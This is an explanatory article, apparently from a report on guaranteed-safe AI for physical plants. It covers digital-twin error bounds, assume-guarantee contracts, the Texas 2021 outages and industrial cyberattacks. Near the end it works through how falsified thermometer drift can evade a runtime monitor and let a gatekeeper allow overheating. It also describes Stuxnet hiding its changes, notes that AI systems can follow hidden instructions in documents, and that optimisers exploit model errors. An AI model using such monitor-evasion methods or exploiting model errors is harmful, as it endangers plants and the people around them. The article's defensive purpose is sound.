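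Engineers usually build twins to predict well on average, but a proof needs a model that covers everything that can happen. Suppose one twin of the heated vessel is wrong by 0.1 °C in 999 hours out of 1,000 and by 10 °C in the other, while a second twin is always wrong by 1 °C. The first has an average error of about 0.11 °C and looks nine times better. The second is more useful for a proof, because adding a margin of 1 °C to its predictions gives a sound overapproximation. The first would need a margin of 10 °C, and nobody would know this unless the test data included the bad hour.

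### How accurate are real twins?

Recent studies of real equipment mostly report average errors. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) models the cooling of a working data centre. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) models the liquid cooling of Frontier, an American supercomputer. *Implementation of an Electric Drive Digital Twin in a Networked Test Lab* (2026) covers an electric motor, and *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins for desiccant-based low-dew-point air-conditioning systems* (2026) covers a plant that produces very dry air.

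| Equipment | Reported error | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | 0.5 to 2.9 per cent on average, for six quantities | The temperature of the air entering the servers, which must stay between 18 and 27 °C |
| Frontier's cooling | 0.55 to 0.91 °C (root mean square, an average that gives large errors more weight) | Maintenance shutdowns and sensor faults |
| Electric motor | 0.04 and 0.41 per cent of speed on average, in two tests | The size of the brief, larger errors after sudden changes in load |
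| Air-conditioning plant | 4.8 per cent for heater power | Variation within each test, because the comparison used steady averages |

The air-conditioning figure is the largest percentage in the table, but it comes from one of the better tests because the engineers had not used that measurement to calibrate the twin. The twin also did well in an operating mode they had not calibrated it for, predicting a dew point of 5.02 °C against a measured 5.10 °C. Zhang and colleagues calculated their errors while fitting the twin to past measurements, which is an easier test.

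The Frontier study covers a full year of readings taken every ten minutes. But Jadhav and Liu removed 2,683 of the 49,869 records, about 5 per cent, and a proof has to cover many of the events they removed. The test on the remaining records was also weak. The twin uses the heat given off by the computers to predict the temperature of the water returning from them, but whoever compiled the data had calculated that heat from the same return temperatures instead of measuring it independently.

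Jadhav and Liu noticed this and used a different value for the coolant's heat capacity so that the twin would not simply reverse the calculation. The two values differ by 6 per cent. In the loop with the largest error, the water warms by 13.8 °C on average, and 6 per cent of that is about 0.8 °C, close to the reported error of 0.91 °C. The error therefore comes mostly from the choice of constant and is weak evidence of how well the twin represents the plant.

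Average accuracy is even less reassuring when an AI uses the twin to choose its actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If a twin wrongly predicts that some valve setting saves energy at no risk, a good optimiser will find that setting and keep using it. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot is trained in the main corridor of a warehouse. It finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but only because the training data included no forklifts there.

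### Turning a twin into a world model

Engineers can make a twin more suitable for proofs by having it predict a range instead of a single value. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe how:

1. Fit the twin to data in the usual way.
2. Add error terms wherever the plant may differ from the equations, such as in a pressure or a sensor reading, and set a limit on each.
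3. Calculate the range of readings that the model now allows at each moment.
4. Check that every recorded run stays inside the range, and widen the limits if one does not.

In practice, an optimisation program finds limits that cover all the recordings while keeping the predicted ranges small.

The aim is *reachset conformance*, meaning the model's range at each moment contains every reading the real system could produce. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) explains that this property is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety results from a model to a real system. But nobody can observe everything a real plant might do, so engineers check the model against recordings.

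For example, suppose the vessel starts at 60 °C, with a command of 0 and an assumed disturbance of at most 1 °C a minute in either direction. The model allows 59 to 61 °C after one minute, 58 to 62 °C after two, and 57 to 63 °C after three. The readings from a recorded run are 60.5, 61.9 and 63.4 °C. The last reading is out of range, so the engineers have to raise the disturbance limit to about 1.14 °C a minute.

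The recording now passes the check, but the new limit is still too low for the vessel's gatekeeper. The temperature rose by 1.5 °C in the third minute, so a gatekeeper that reads the thermometer every minute and allows for a rise of only 1.14 °C could let the liquid exceed its maximum temperature. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) describes stricter checks, in which the model must be able to reproduce each recorded run as a whole or step by step. Here, these would raise the limit to 1.5 °C. In the paper's experiments, models fitted with the looser check could not fully reproduce any of the new runs.

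### What recorded data can guarantee

A model that covers every past run may still fail on the next one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting error limits with a known chance of covering the next run. An engineer notes the largest error in each of 99 runs, ranks these errors, and uses the 95th smallest as the limit. The next run then has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying within the limit, whatever the distribution of errors. Using the largest of the 99 errors raises this to 99 per cent, because the next run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 runs and so has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being the worst.

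This reasoning assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Its guarantee is also only an average over the sets of runs an engineer might have collected, so coverage can fall short for a particular set. On a simulated drone, a conformal version of the method in Lützow and colleagues covered less than 90 per cent of new runs in up to 12 of 50 repetitions, although its average coverage was about as high as the theory requires. The guarantee also averages over operating conditions, so if one run in 100 starts from cold, a model that fails on every cold start can still cover 99 per cent of runs.

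Setting several limits at once takes more data. With *d* limits and *n* test runs, the expected probability of covering a new run is at least 1 − *d*/(*n* + 1). In the study with Urbano, Lützow and colleagues tried their method on a car brake. They set six limits from six braking runs under different conditions, including wet and corroded surfaces, and the resulting ranges also contained two runs they had held back. This is encouraging, but the formula guarantees an expected probability of only 1 − 6/7, about 14 per cent. Guaranteeing 99 per cent with six limits would take 599 runs. The researchers acknowledge that useful guarantees would require many more tests.

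With more data, the guarantees become reasonably strong. Using 200 recordings from an industrial robot, Lützow and colleagues built models with an expected coverage of at least 97 per cent, and these covered about 98 per cent of new recordings. The team had smoothed the signals and kept only ten readings a second, so the guarantee does not apply to brief jolts that the smoothing removed.

### The arithmetic of rare events

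Coverage of 97 or 99 per cent is far below what people expect of dangerous equipment. Suppose a plant has completed *n* independent trials without a failure, and each trial has the same unknown probability *p* of failing. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper limit on *p*, which is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A claim of one in a million needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. The same rule applies to a model with a single fitted limit, where a trial is a recorded run and a failure is a new run that goes out of range.

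A vessel that processes three batches a day would take about 2,700 years to complete three million. A thousand identical vessels would take less than three years, but one bad delivery of ingredients could affect many of them at once, so their batches would not be independent. Taking readings more often doesn't solve the problem either. Frontier's tens of thousands of records cover only one summer.

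Claims of very small failure probabilities therefore have to rest mainly on physics and design. Engineers don't need three million trials to show that a heater cannot draw more power than its wiring can carry. They can also combine safeguards. Showing that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes 3,000 trials. If two safeguards each meet that standard and fail independently, both fail together less than once in a million uses, with about 90 per cent confidence. This result depends heavily on independence, which was missing in the Iberian blackout, where many plants disconnected for the same reason.

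This is a reason to keep two models. The AI can use the detailed twin to search for good plans, while the verifier checks each plan against a simpler model that has wide limits and that people can inspect.

### When the plant changes

Data from before a change may not describe the plant afterwards, so the assumption of exchangeability fails. After fitting their brake model, Lützow and colleagues doubled the gain in the brake's pressure-control software. The pressure then built up faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the next run, the measurements left the range that had contained all eight earlier runs. Recalculating the limits was easy, but a single run cannot restore a statistical guarantee. If a plant has changed and there are no new data yet, the researchers advise engineers to widen the limits by judgement, which they acknowledge provides no statistical guarantee.

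Installing an AI controller can have the same effect. If the previous controller never ran the pumps slowly on a hot day, the recordings contain no evidence about what happens when the AI does.

A runtime monitor can detect some changes, but the alarm may come after the damage, as it could with the vessel's contaminated ingredient. A change can also stay hidden until the controller takes an action that reveals it. If a technician replaces the vessel's heater with one twice as powerful and nobody updates the model, the monitor may not detect the mismatch until the controller applies strong heating.

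Gradual wear takes longer to detect. Suppose the differences between measurement and prediction normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and a fouled pipe shifts their average by 0.1 °C. The monitor would need about 225 readings, or nearly four hours at one a minute, to distinguish this shift from chance with reasonable confidence. The controller seldom uses the emergency cooling, so wear there may not show up at all, and staff need to test it regularly.

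A faulty sensor can hide an error from the monitor. If the thermometer's reading drifts 0.1 °C lower each day, it changes by less than 0.0001 °C per minute, and the monitor never raises an alarm. After 50 days the liquid can be at 85 °C while the display reads 80 °C. A second thermometer would expose the fault, unless both drift for the same reason or an attacker falsifies both readings.

Some checks are slow because they compare totals that take time to accumulate. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) describes a twin of a car-parts production line that engineers validate by comparing the number of parts it predicts each day with the number the line makes. Daily totals may be enough for planning production, but a fault that begins in the morning might not show until the day's parts are counted.

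Automatic updating, a defining feature of digital twins, can also cause trouble. A twin that keeps adjusting to a slowly failing cooler will model the failure as normal, so the monitor will detect no disagreement. The proof also applies only to the version of the model that the verifier checked. If an update narrows the limits, the proof still holds, because the verifier has already covered a wider range. If it widens or shifts them, the verifier has to run again before the AI continues. Delgrange wants to make this rechecking continuous, with the verifier responding as new data update the estimate of the model's error. Current error estimates often assume that the data do not change in character or that the system has already visited every state.

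### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Dickson raises a more basic objection to guaranteed-safe AI. Proofs are about symbols, so they can cover at most a rough approximation of how a physical system behaves, and only over short periods. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its onboard computer system for design errors, but the proof did not cover the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail. Dickson also points to driverless cars, which still rely on noisy sensors and approximate models despite heavy investment. None comes with a proof that it will not crash.

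Ammann replies that the model only needs to be a sound overapproximation and can often leave out small-scale detail. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the ball's contact with the bat's soft rubber, which the engineers represented with three extra springs. By her account, this was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on the resulting error, and suggests that a runtime monitor could detect when the real ball departs from the simulation and switch to a backup controller.

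The robot is good evidence that a useful model does not have to reproduce all the physics, but weak evidence that such a model can support a proof. To win at table tennis, the robot only needs the springs to be right most of the time, because a bad prediction loses one point. A monitor helps, but it detects a strange bounce only after it has happened.

A better answer to Dickson would be to choose a safety requirement that does not depend on the rubber. To prove that the bat never crosses the net, engineers need to know where the robot is fixed and how far its arm can reach, but not how the ball bounces. Similarly, the vessel's proof covers every reaction that releases no more than a stated amount of heat. In such cases the dispute is only about whether an inspector can confirm a few physical limits, which is often possible. When the harm depends on the part that is hard to model, as with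 a drone flying among people, Dickson's doubts are justified for now.

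## Can proofs about separate facilities be combined?

A proof about one factory has to assume that electricity, water and materials arrive from outside. Engineers could remove these assumptions by modelling the factory together with everything it depends on, but the model soon becomes too large to check. If a verifier divides the range of each state variable into 100 slices, checking ten four-variable facilities separately means covering a billion cells in total. A single model of all ten has 40 variables and 10<sup>80</sup> cells.

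A single proof would also need a model of every facility, and companies are often unwilling to share information, as HASH found in supply chains. Replacing one pump could mean checking everything again. Dalrymple wanted models that connect across fields, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in a model of the electricity grid. Engineers connect the proofs as well by using assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a component will do if its surroundings meet certain conditions.

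### Writing the contracts

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (*A*, *G*) of sets of possible histories of the facilities. A history records all the facilities' temperatures, flows and power levels over time. The assumption *A* contains the histories in which the component's surroundings meet the contract's conditions. The guarantee *G* contains the histories in which the component does what its owner promised. A component satisfies its contract if each of its possible histories in *A* is also in *G*.

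In an invented example, a factory needs cooling water at 20 °C or below. The cooling plant next door needs at least 2 MW of power from the factory's generator.

| Component | Assumption | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | The water is at 20 °C or below | The generator sends at least 2 MW |
| Cooling plant | At least 2 MW arrives | The water is at 20 °C or below |

The algebra is simpler when contracts are in saturated form, which means that *G* also includes every history outside *A*. The factory's guarantee then contains all histories in which it sends 2 MW, plus all those in which the water was too warm. This doesn't make the contract easier to satisfy, because the factory's owner never promised anything about warm water. For two saturated contracts, *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the combined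 contract as

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂)

Here ∩ means "and", ∪ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The joint guarantee is that both components keep their contracts. The joint assumption is that either both components' assumptions hold or at least one component breaks its contract.

The assumption includes broken contracts so that the outside world doesn't have to provide what the components provide for each other. Suppose the cooling plant ran on power from the national grid instead. If that power arrived and the water was still too warm, the cooling plant would have broken its contract, so the formula already covers this case. As long as both components work, the outside world only has to supply grid power. Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021), in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, prove that contracts combine in this way in any network without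 loops.

Contracts also make it easier to replace equipment. A new cooling plant that needs only 1.5 MW and delivers water at 18 °C assumes less and promises more, so the factory's proof still holds. Software can do much of the algebra needed to combine contracts. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool for this, and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) extends the approach to promises about what must always or repeatedly happen. Such tools can remove internal quantities, such as the water temperature, so that the combined contract covers only what crosses the outer boundary. They can also use the contract for the whole site to work out what a missing component would have to promise.

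### Why promises in a circle prove nothing

In the original example, each side's assumption is the other side's promise. The contracts rule out the cases in which only one promise holds, but they allow both to fail.

| Water at 20 °C or below? | At least 2 MW? | Do both sides keep their contracts? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No, the factory has broken its contract |
| No | Yes | No, the cooling plant has broken its contract |
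| No | No | Yes |

The formula gives the same answer. The joint guarantee is that the site has both cold water and power or has neither, and the joint assumption is that it has at least one of them. The combined contract therefore establishes that the site has both if it has either, but not that it ever has either. In the same way, two neighbours who each promise to pay for a fence if the other pays can both keep their promises without paying anything.

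The argument becomes valid if each promise depends only on what the other side did earlier. Suppose a tank keeps the water cold for at least a minute after the power drops, and the generator can run for at least a minute after the water warms. The promises can then be:

- The water is at 20 °C or below in minute *n* if at least 2 MW arrived in every minute before *n*.
- The generator sends at least 2 MW in minute *n* if the water was at 20 °C or below in every minute before *n*.

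Minute 1 has no earlier minute to depend on, so both sides must meet their guarantees unconditionally. Engineers can arrange this with a full tank of cold water and a separate starter generator. Both conditions then hold in minute 1, so they hold in minute 2, and so on. A failure would require one side to break its guarantee even though the other had met all of its own.

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, express this as a requirement that a component keep its guarantee until after its surroundings have violated the assumption. They show which guarantees the method suits with an example of two programs that repeatedly copy each other's number, both starting from 0. Each program can guarantee that its number will always be 0 if the other's is, and both numbers stay at 0. Each can also guarantee that its number will eventually be 1 if the other's is, but the numbers still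 stay at 0. The method works for the "always" guarantees because one program would have to break its guarantee first, which the requirement forbids, but it fails for the "eventually" guarantees because they are not broken at any particular moment.

Contracts between the factory and the cooling plant can therefore show that the water never gets too warm, but not that cooling resumes after a shutdown. If both sides have stopped, each may wait indefinitely for the other. One solution is to start from something one side can do without the other. Suppose the cooling plant can pump river water at 25 °C without power from the factory, and the generator can produce 2 MW with water at that temperature. The cooling plant then gets its 2 MW and can cool the water to 20 °C. The circular rule in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) follows this pattern and also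 applies to systems that behave partly at random.

### When time has no steps

Continuous time creates a further difficulty. Saoud and colleagues give a counterexample in which a component's output *x* starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the square root of its input. The component satisfies the simple contract that *x* stays at zero if the input does. If *x* is fed back as the input, it can still stay at zero, but *x* = *t*²/4 also satisfies the equation, so the loop can leave zero even though the component has kept its contract. There is no first moment at which *x* is above zero, because whenever it is above zero, it was already above zero slightly earlier.

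A short delay anywhere in the loop removes the problem, and so does a component that reads its input only at intervals. A margin can also work. If the cooling plant is guaranteed to keep its water at or below 19 °C and the factory can tolerate 20 °C, the water takes time to warm from 19 °C to 20 °C because its temperature cannot jump. Saoud and colleagues prove that one component with such a delay or margin is enough for each loop, under some technical conditions. They also show that guarantees of staying within fixed limits need neither a delay nor a margin if the equations never respond too sharply to a small change. The square root does not meet this condition because its slope at zero is infinite.

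### Disturbances that shrink as they go round

Contracts with fixed limits do not distinguish between small and large deviations within those limits. Small-gain conditions instead depend on how much of a disturbance each component passes on. Suppose the water is normally at 17 °C and a hot day warms it by 1 °C. Each extra degree reduces the generator's output by 0.1 MW, and each 0.1 MW lost warms the water by another 0.5 °C. The first trip round the loop therefore adds 0.5 °C, the second adds 0.25 °C, and so on, for a total rise of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 °C.

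| Warming per degree after one trip round the loop | Total rise from a 1 °C disturbance | Final water temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 2 °C | 19 °C |
| 0.8 °C | 5 °C | 22 °C, above the limit |
| 1.2 °C | Keeps growing | No limit in this model |

The small-gain condition is that the product of the components' gains around the loop is less than 1. For components whose response isn't proportional to their input, the version in *A Lyapunov-Based Small-Gain Theorem for Fixed-Time ISS* (2025) requires a disturbance of any size *s* to be smaller than *s* after one trip around the loop. The system in the middle row of the table meets the condition but still breaks the 20 °C limit, so engineers have to check the total as well.

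Automatic protection can make the condition fail. If the generator trips when the water reaches 21 °C, a rise of 0.1 °C from 20.9 °C cuts all the power. The engineers then have to prove that no disturbance ever brings the water to 21 °C, and use the small-gain argument only below that temperature.

*A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* combines the two methods. Its contracts contain adjustable quantities, such as the size of a deviation, and can guarantee that something will keep happening or that something will never happen. In the worked example, they are used to certify that congestion on two linked stretches of freeway is intermittent.

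Engineers can also use small-gain conditions to combine barrier certificates, which are functions that mark off a region a system never leaves. *Compositional Synthesis of Control Barrier Certificates for Networks of Stochastic Systems* (2021) notes that the results can be conservative if the separate certificates were chosen without planning to combine them, and proposes an optimisation program to find compatible certificates. The facilities' owners then have to coordinate while they are still designing their controllers, which gives up some of the independence that made contracts attractive.

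### Capucci and Myers on combining Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system, much like stored energy. The number is zero at the desired operating point and positive elsewhere, and it falls over time if nothing disturbs the system. Engineers use these functions to prove that equipment settles after a disturbance. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) provides a general way to combine Lyapunov functions.

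In their method, the wiring between components gets its own certificate. The wiring passes if the components' guarantees, together with whatever the outside world supplies, imply every component's assumptions, and if the components' guarantees also imply the guarantee for the whole system. The proofs about the components then carry over unchanged.

For Lyapunov functions, the check involves a quantity called slack. Suppose that two machines have Lyapunov functions *V*₁ and *V*₂, each falling at a rate equal to its own value. A link from machine 1 disturbs machine 2 and pushes *V*₂ up at a rate of 0.6 × *V*₁. The sum of the two functions then changes at the rate

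−*V*₁ − *V*₂ + 0.6*V*₁ = −0.4*V*₁ − *V*₂

The sum still falls, so it is a Lyapunov function for the pair. The link uses up 60 per cent of machine 1's natural decline, and this used-up share is the slack. With an equal link in the other direction, the sum would fall at 0.4 × (*V*₁ + *V*₂). If both links had a strength of 1.2, the sum would rise, and no weighted sum would work either, because the small-gain condition fails. Slacks add up as engineers join one wiring diagram to another, so each new layer of connections leaves less of the natural decline for the next layer.

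Capucci and Myers also prove that a certificate for a simplified model carries over to a more detailed system if the simplified model correctly tracks the detailed one. This could let a company publish a simple certified model of its plant and keep the details private.

The work is pure theory so far. Its example for Lyapunov functions is two systems in series, which earlier researchers had already shown how to combine. Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to future work. They also hope to extend the method to supermartingales, which would let facilities combine limits on the probability of failure. Both had grants from ARIA.

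Practical demonstrations are scarce. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) uses a small direct-current electricity grid as its case study, and *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) includes time explicitly in contracts for the software that directs traffic through computer networks. These examples show that the mathematics can handle realistic kinds of system, but a demonstration that separate companies could run real plants under linked certificates still seems to be missing.

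### Texas, February 2021

The gas and electricity systems of Texas depend on each other much as the factory and cooling plant do. Many power stations burn gas, and gas wells and processing plants need electricity. In February 2021 the two systems failed together. The US energy regulator FERC and the grid reliability body NERC published their official inquiry as *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

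Late on 14 February, as an Arctic front moved in, demand on the main Texas grid reached a winter record of 69,871 MW and power stations began to fail in large numbers. At 1:20 the next morning the grid's operator, ERCOT, started cutting off customers to keep supply and demand in balance. At one point its staff had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 MW of generators from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the entire grid. They succeeded, but the cuts reached 20,000 MW and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power. At least 210 died during the event, most of them from causes connected to the outages.

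One failure came from a connection missing from the plans for cutting off customers. The plans spared critical users such as hospitals, but most of the gas facilities that the inquiry surveyed were not listed as critical. Cutting power to save the grid therefore also cut the supply of fuel to power stations, which ERCOT had not anticipated. Two of the grid's safeguards also shared circuits. Texas reserves at least a quarter of its demand for automatic cuts in a sudden emergency, but the manual cuts were so large that staff had to use some of the reserved circuits, which were then unavailable for automatic cuts.

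The loop between gas and electricity made the crisis worse, but it was probably not the main cause. FERC and NERC found that 60 per cent of the gas-fired generating units with fuel problems had run into trouble before ERCOT's first cuts. Loss of power accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the fall in gas production. Some of that power loss came from storm damage to power lines, and nobody knows the exact share due to deliberate cuts.

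The larger problem was that the failures had a shared cause. The cold froze wells and power stations at the same time and made people turn up their heating. At the worst point, gas production in Texas was 70 per cent below its January average. Across Texas and neighbouring regions, freezing caused 44 per cent of the generators' outages and other failures, and fuel problems caused 31 per cent.

If two power stations each fail on one winter day in 100, the chance that at least one fails on a given winter day is at most 2 in 100, even if both failures have the same cause. Engineers who combine certificates can therefore safely add failure probabilities, provided each figure includes the effect of the cold. They cannot safely multiply them to calculate the chance that a station and its spare both fail, because the failures, like those in Spain, are not independent.

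Some assumptions also went unmonitored. Owners had stated the lowest temperature at which each generating unit was designed to run, yet 81 per cent of freeze-related outages happened above that temperature. Winter forecasts counted gas-fired units at full capacity even if they had no firm contract for fuel or pipeline space. Only 29 per cent of the units with fuel-related outages had firm contracts for both. Many pipeline companies pointed out that they had met all their firm commitments, so power stations can run out of gas even when suppliers honour their contracts.

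### What contracts could have caught

Engineers could have found the missing connection without advanced mathematics. A contract for a gas well would have listed electricity among its assumptions. They would then have looked for a matching guarantee of supply from the grid, and most of the surveyed facilities had none. Texas has since passed a law that requires something similar. Officials must map the electricity supply chain every year and set rules for giving gas facilities priority for power. Only facilities prepared to run in a weather emergency can qualify. The law also provides for inspections, which are needed to verify stated design temperatures.

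Contracts help less when a single cause affects several facilities. When engineers combine contracts, the resulting guarantee applies only while the outside conditions in every contract hold at once. For example, one power station may need temperatures above −5 °C, another a full reservoir and a third an open port. With thousands of facilities, there may be few days when every condition holds, and on the other days there is no guarantee for the system as a whole.

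Designers can limit the damage by giving each facility a second, weaker contract that assumes nothing about its neighbours, such as a guarantee that it can shut down safely without outside power or water. If the factory has a battery and enough cold water in its tank, a failure at a neighbouring facility will stop production but will not cause an accident. A monitor at each boundary has to detect the broken assumption early enough to start the shutdown. This approach suits factories and laboratories, but not an electricity grid, which has no safe way to shut down.

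## Does a physical boundary keep attackers and outside influences away?

A locked building keeps most strangers out, but every working plant has to let in some people, files and messages, and attackers have used these to get in. Such attacks can invalidate a safety proof, which usually assumes that sensor readings are accurate and that equipment follows the approved controller's commands and no others.

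### What isolation means in practice

An industrial control system is the set of computers, sensors and networks that operate physical equipment such as valves, breakers and motors. The strictest way to isolate one is an air gap, where no cable or radio link connects it to any other network. Many plants instead use a firewall, which lets through only approved kinds of traffic. Some use a one-way link, hardware that can send data out but cannot receive any.

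| Remaining link | Why the plant keeps it | What can come in |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance laptops | Engineers need them to program the controllers | An altered control program |
| Removable drives | Staff use them to move files to isolated computers | Malicious software |
| Suppliers' updates | They fix faults | Software that someone tampered with before delivery |
| Staff and contractors | Equipment needs repair | Mistakes, stolen passwords, deliberate sabotage |
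| Remote access | Many sites have no permanent staff | An intruder using a real account |
| Data links to a grid operator | The operator has to monitor and direct the site | An intruder from another site on the same network |

An air gap removes remote access and data links, but the plant still needs people, laptops and updates.

### What an attacker does to a proof

In the example of the heated vessel with the 80 °C limit, the gatekeeper reads a thermometer and blocks any command above 78 − *x*. The effect of an attack depends on which part the attacker controls.

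| Part under the attacker's control | Does the guarantee survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Yes | The proof covers every controller, including a hijacked one |
| The thermometer | No | The gatekeeper applies the right rule to the wrong temperature |
| The gatekeeper, or the wiring to the heater | No | Nothing enforces the rule |
| The cooling system | No | The rule relies on full cooling being available |

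Protection against hijacking is valuable because an AI that reads outside documents can follow instructions hidden in them. The FBI's public warning *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) advises that internal systems that read untrusted material should not be able to change settings without a person's approval. A gatekeeper offers more protection because it can block an unsafe command that a tired person might approve.

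In the other three cases the proof is still correct, but the plant no longer matches the world model. A runtime monitor can detect crude tampering. If the thermometer sticks at 70 °C while the heater runs at 5, the monitor calculates a disturbance of 70 − 70 − 5 = −5, which is outside the permitted range of −2 to 2. A careful attacker can avoid detection by making the readings drift gradually from the true temperature, as a faulty thermometer might, but much faster. If the real disturbance is zero, the attacker can understate each minute's temperature change by 2 °C, and the calculated disturbance will stay at −2, which is within the range. After ten minutes the liquid can be at 80 °C while the thermometer shows 60 °C, and the gatekeeper will allow full heating.

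### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Engineers often program industrial controllers from computers with no network connection. Stuxnet could copy itself onto removable drives, and researchers at the security company Symantec, who published a long analysis in 2011, think it reached such computers this way. A contractor or insider may have carried it into the plant, perhaps unknowingly, though the researchers call their reconstruction speculation. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an earlier version that spread only through the project files engineers use to program controllers. Either way, harmful code could reach a computer that had no network connection.

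Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in fast, fragile centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two separate attacks in Stuxnet, one on rotor speed and one on gas pressure. The pressure attack took over the plant's protection system, which isolates failing centrifuges and releases excess gas. The malicious code sat between the legitimate control program and the equipment, where it controlled when the program ran and cut off its direct access to the real signals. A proof that the control program was correct would have remained valid, even though the program no longer controlled the equipment. Stuxnet also hid its changes from anyone who inspected the controllers.

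Stuxnet's physical effect is less certain than its fame suggests. Langner notes that no outsider knows how many controllers it infected, and that the problems inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

### Ukraine and Saudi Arabia

In December 2015, attackers used stolen staff logins to enter the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors through remote access. They opened breakers from the control-room software, which affected about 250,000 people, according to ASIS's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. Staff restored power within hours, mostly by closing breakers by hand at substations. The assumption that only operators could give operators' commands was wrong. The equipment all worked as designed, but a security model that tests one failure at a time doesn't cover someone deliberately opening many breakers.

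A year later, malicious software at a transmission substation near Kyiv sent commands directly to the breakers and cut power to part of the city for about an hour. The equipment accepted the commands because it could not verify their source. The software also contained a tool for disabling protective relays, which disconnect equipment before it is damaged, but the tool did not work.

In 2017 attackers targeted the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Such plants have separate safety controllers that stop the process if, for example, the pressure becomes dangerous. These controllers do much the same job as the backup controller in a simplex architecture. The attackers reached the computer that engineers used to program the controllers and installed their own code on them. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block such changes, but staff had left it in the position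 that permits them.

The code triggered a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down. A US indictment unsealed in 2022 describes two such emergency shutdowns. If the code had worked as intended, the plant could have kept running with no working safety system to shut it down in an emergency. The simplex architecture depends on the assumption that whoever takes over the main controller cannot also reach the backup, and that assumption failed here.

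### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, cyberattacks hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. Britain and the EU have since attributed them to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026).

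The attackers entered the wind and solar farms through remote-access equipment that anyone could reach from the internet and did not require a second proof of identity. They disabled the devices connecting each site to its grid operator, so the operator could no longer monitor or control the site remotely. The turbines and solar panels kept generating electricity. At the large heat plant, security software blocked a program meant to erase data across the plant's computers.

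A smaller heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 residents, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack to one of the wind farms. Both sites exchanged data with the grid operator over a private mobile network that the operator managed. The network's settings allowed any connected device to contact any other, so the attackers could reach the heat plant from the wind farm without going through the plant's firewall.

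The attackers explored the plant's systems for a week and then stopped several controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment. Staff reloaded the control programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The plant at first blamed a contractor because maintenance was under way that day. A runtime monitor could have detected that the turbine had stopped, but it couldn't have identified who stopped it either.

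It was a mistake to assume that a private network could be trusted. The plant's isolation depended on settings chosen by another organisation and on the security of a wind farm that the plant did not control. CERT Polska found that the same settings were common in Poland and believes they are widespread elsewhere. It advises plants that cannot check such a network to trust it no more than they would trust the internet.

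A boundary can easily be incomplete. Polish grid operators require data to pass through a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a wind farm to attack the operator's own systems. The wind farm complied, but the router that carried the data also had an administrative connection, for which nobody had set any requirements, and the attackers used that.

### Putting the attacker in the model

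Designers can treat some attacks as another kind of disturbance. They usually assume that an attacker controls at most a certain number of sensors, and prove that the plant stays safe whatever readings those sensors send.

Suppose an attacker controls at most one of the vessel's thermometers and the others are accurate to within 0.5 °C. The gatekeeper allows for this error by tightening its rule to *u* ≤ 77.5 − *r*, where *r* is the reading it uses.

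| Thermometers | Reading used | Can the attacker cause overheating? | Can the attacker stop production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The only one | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The higher | No | Yes |
| 3 | The middle one | No | No |

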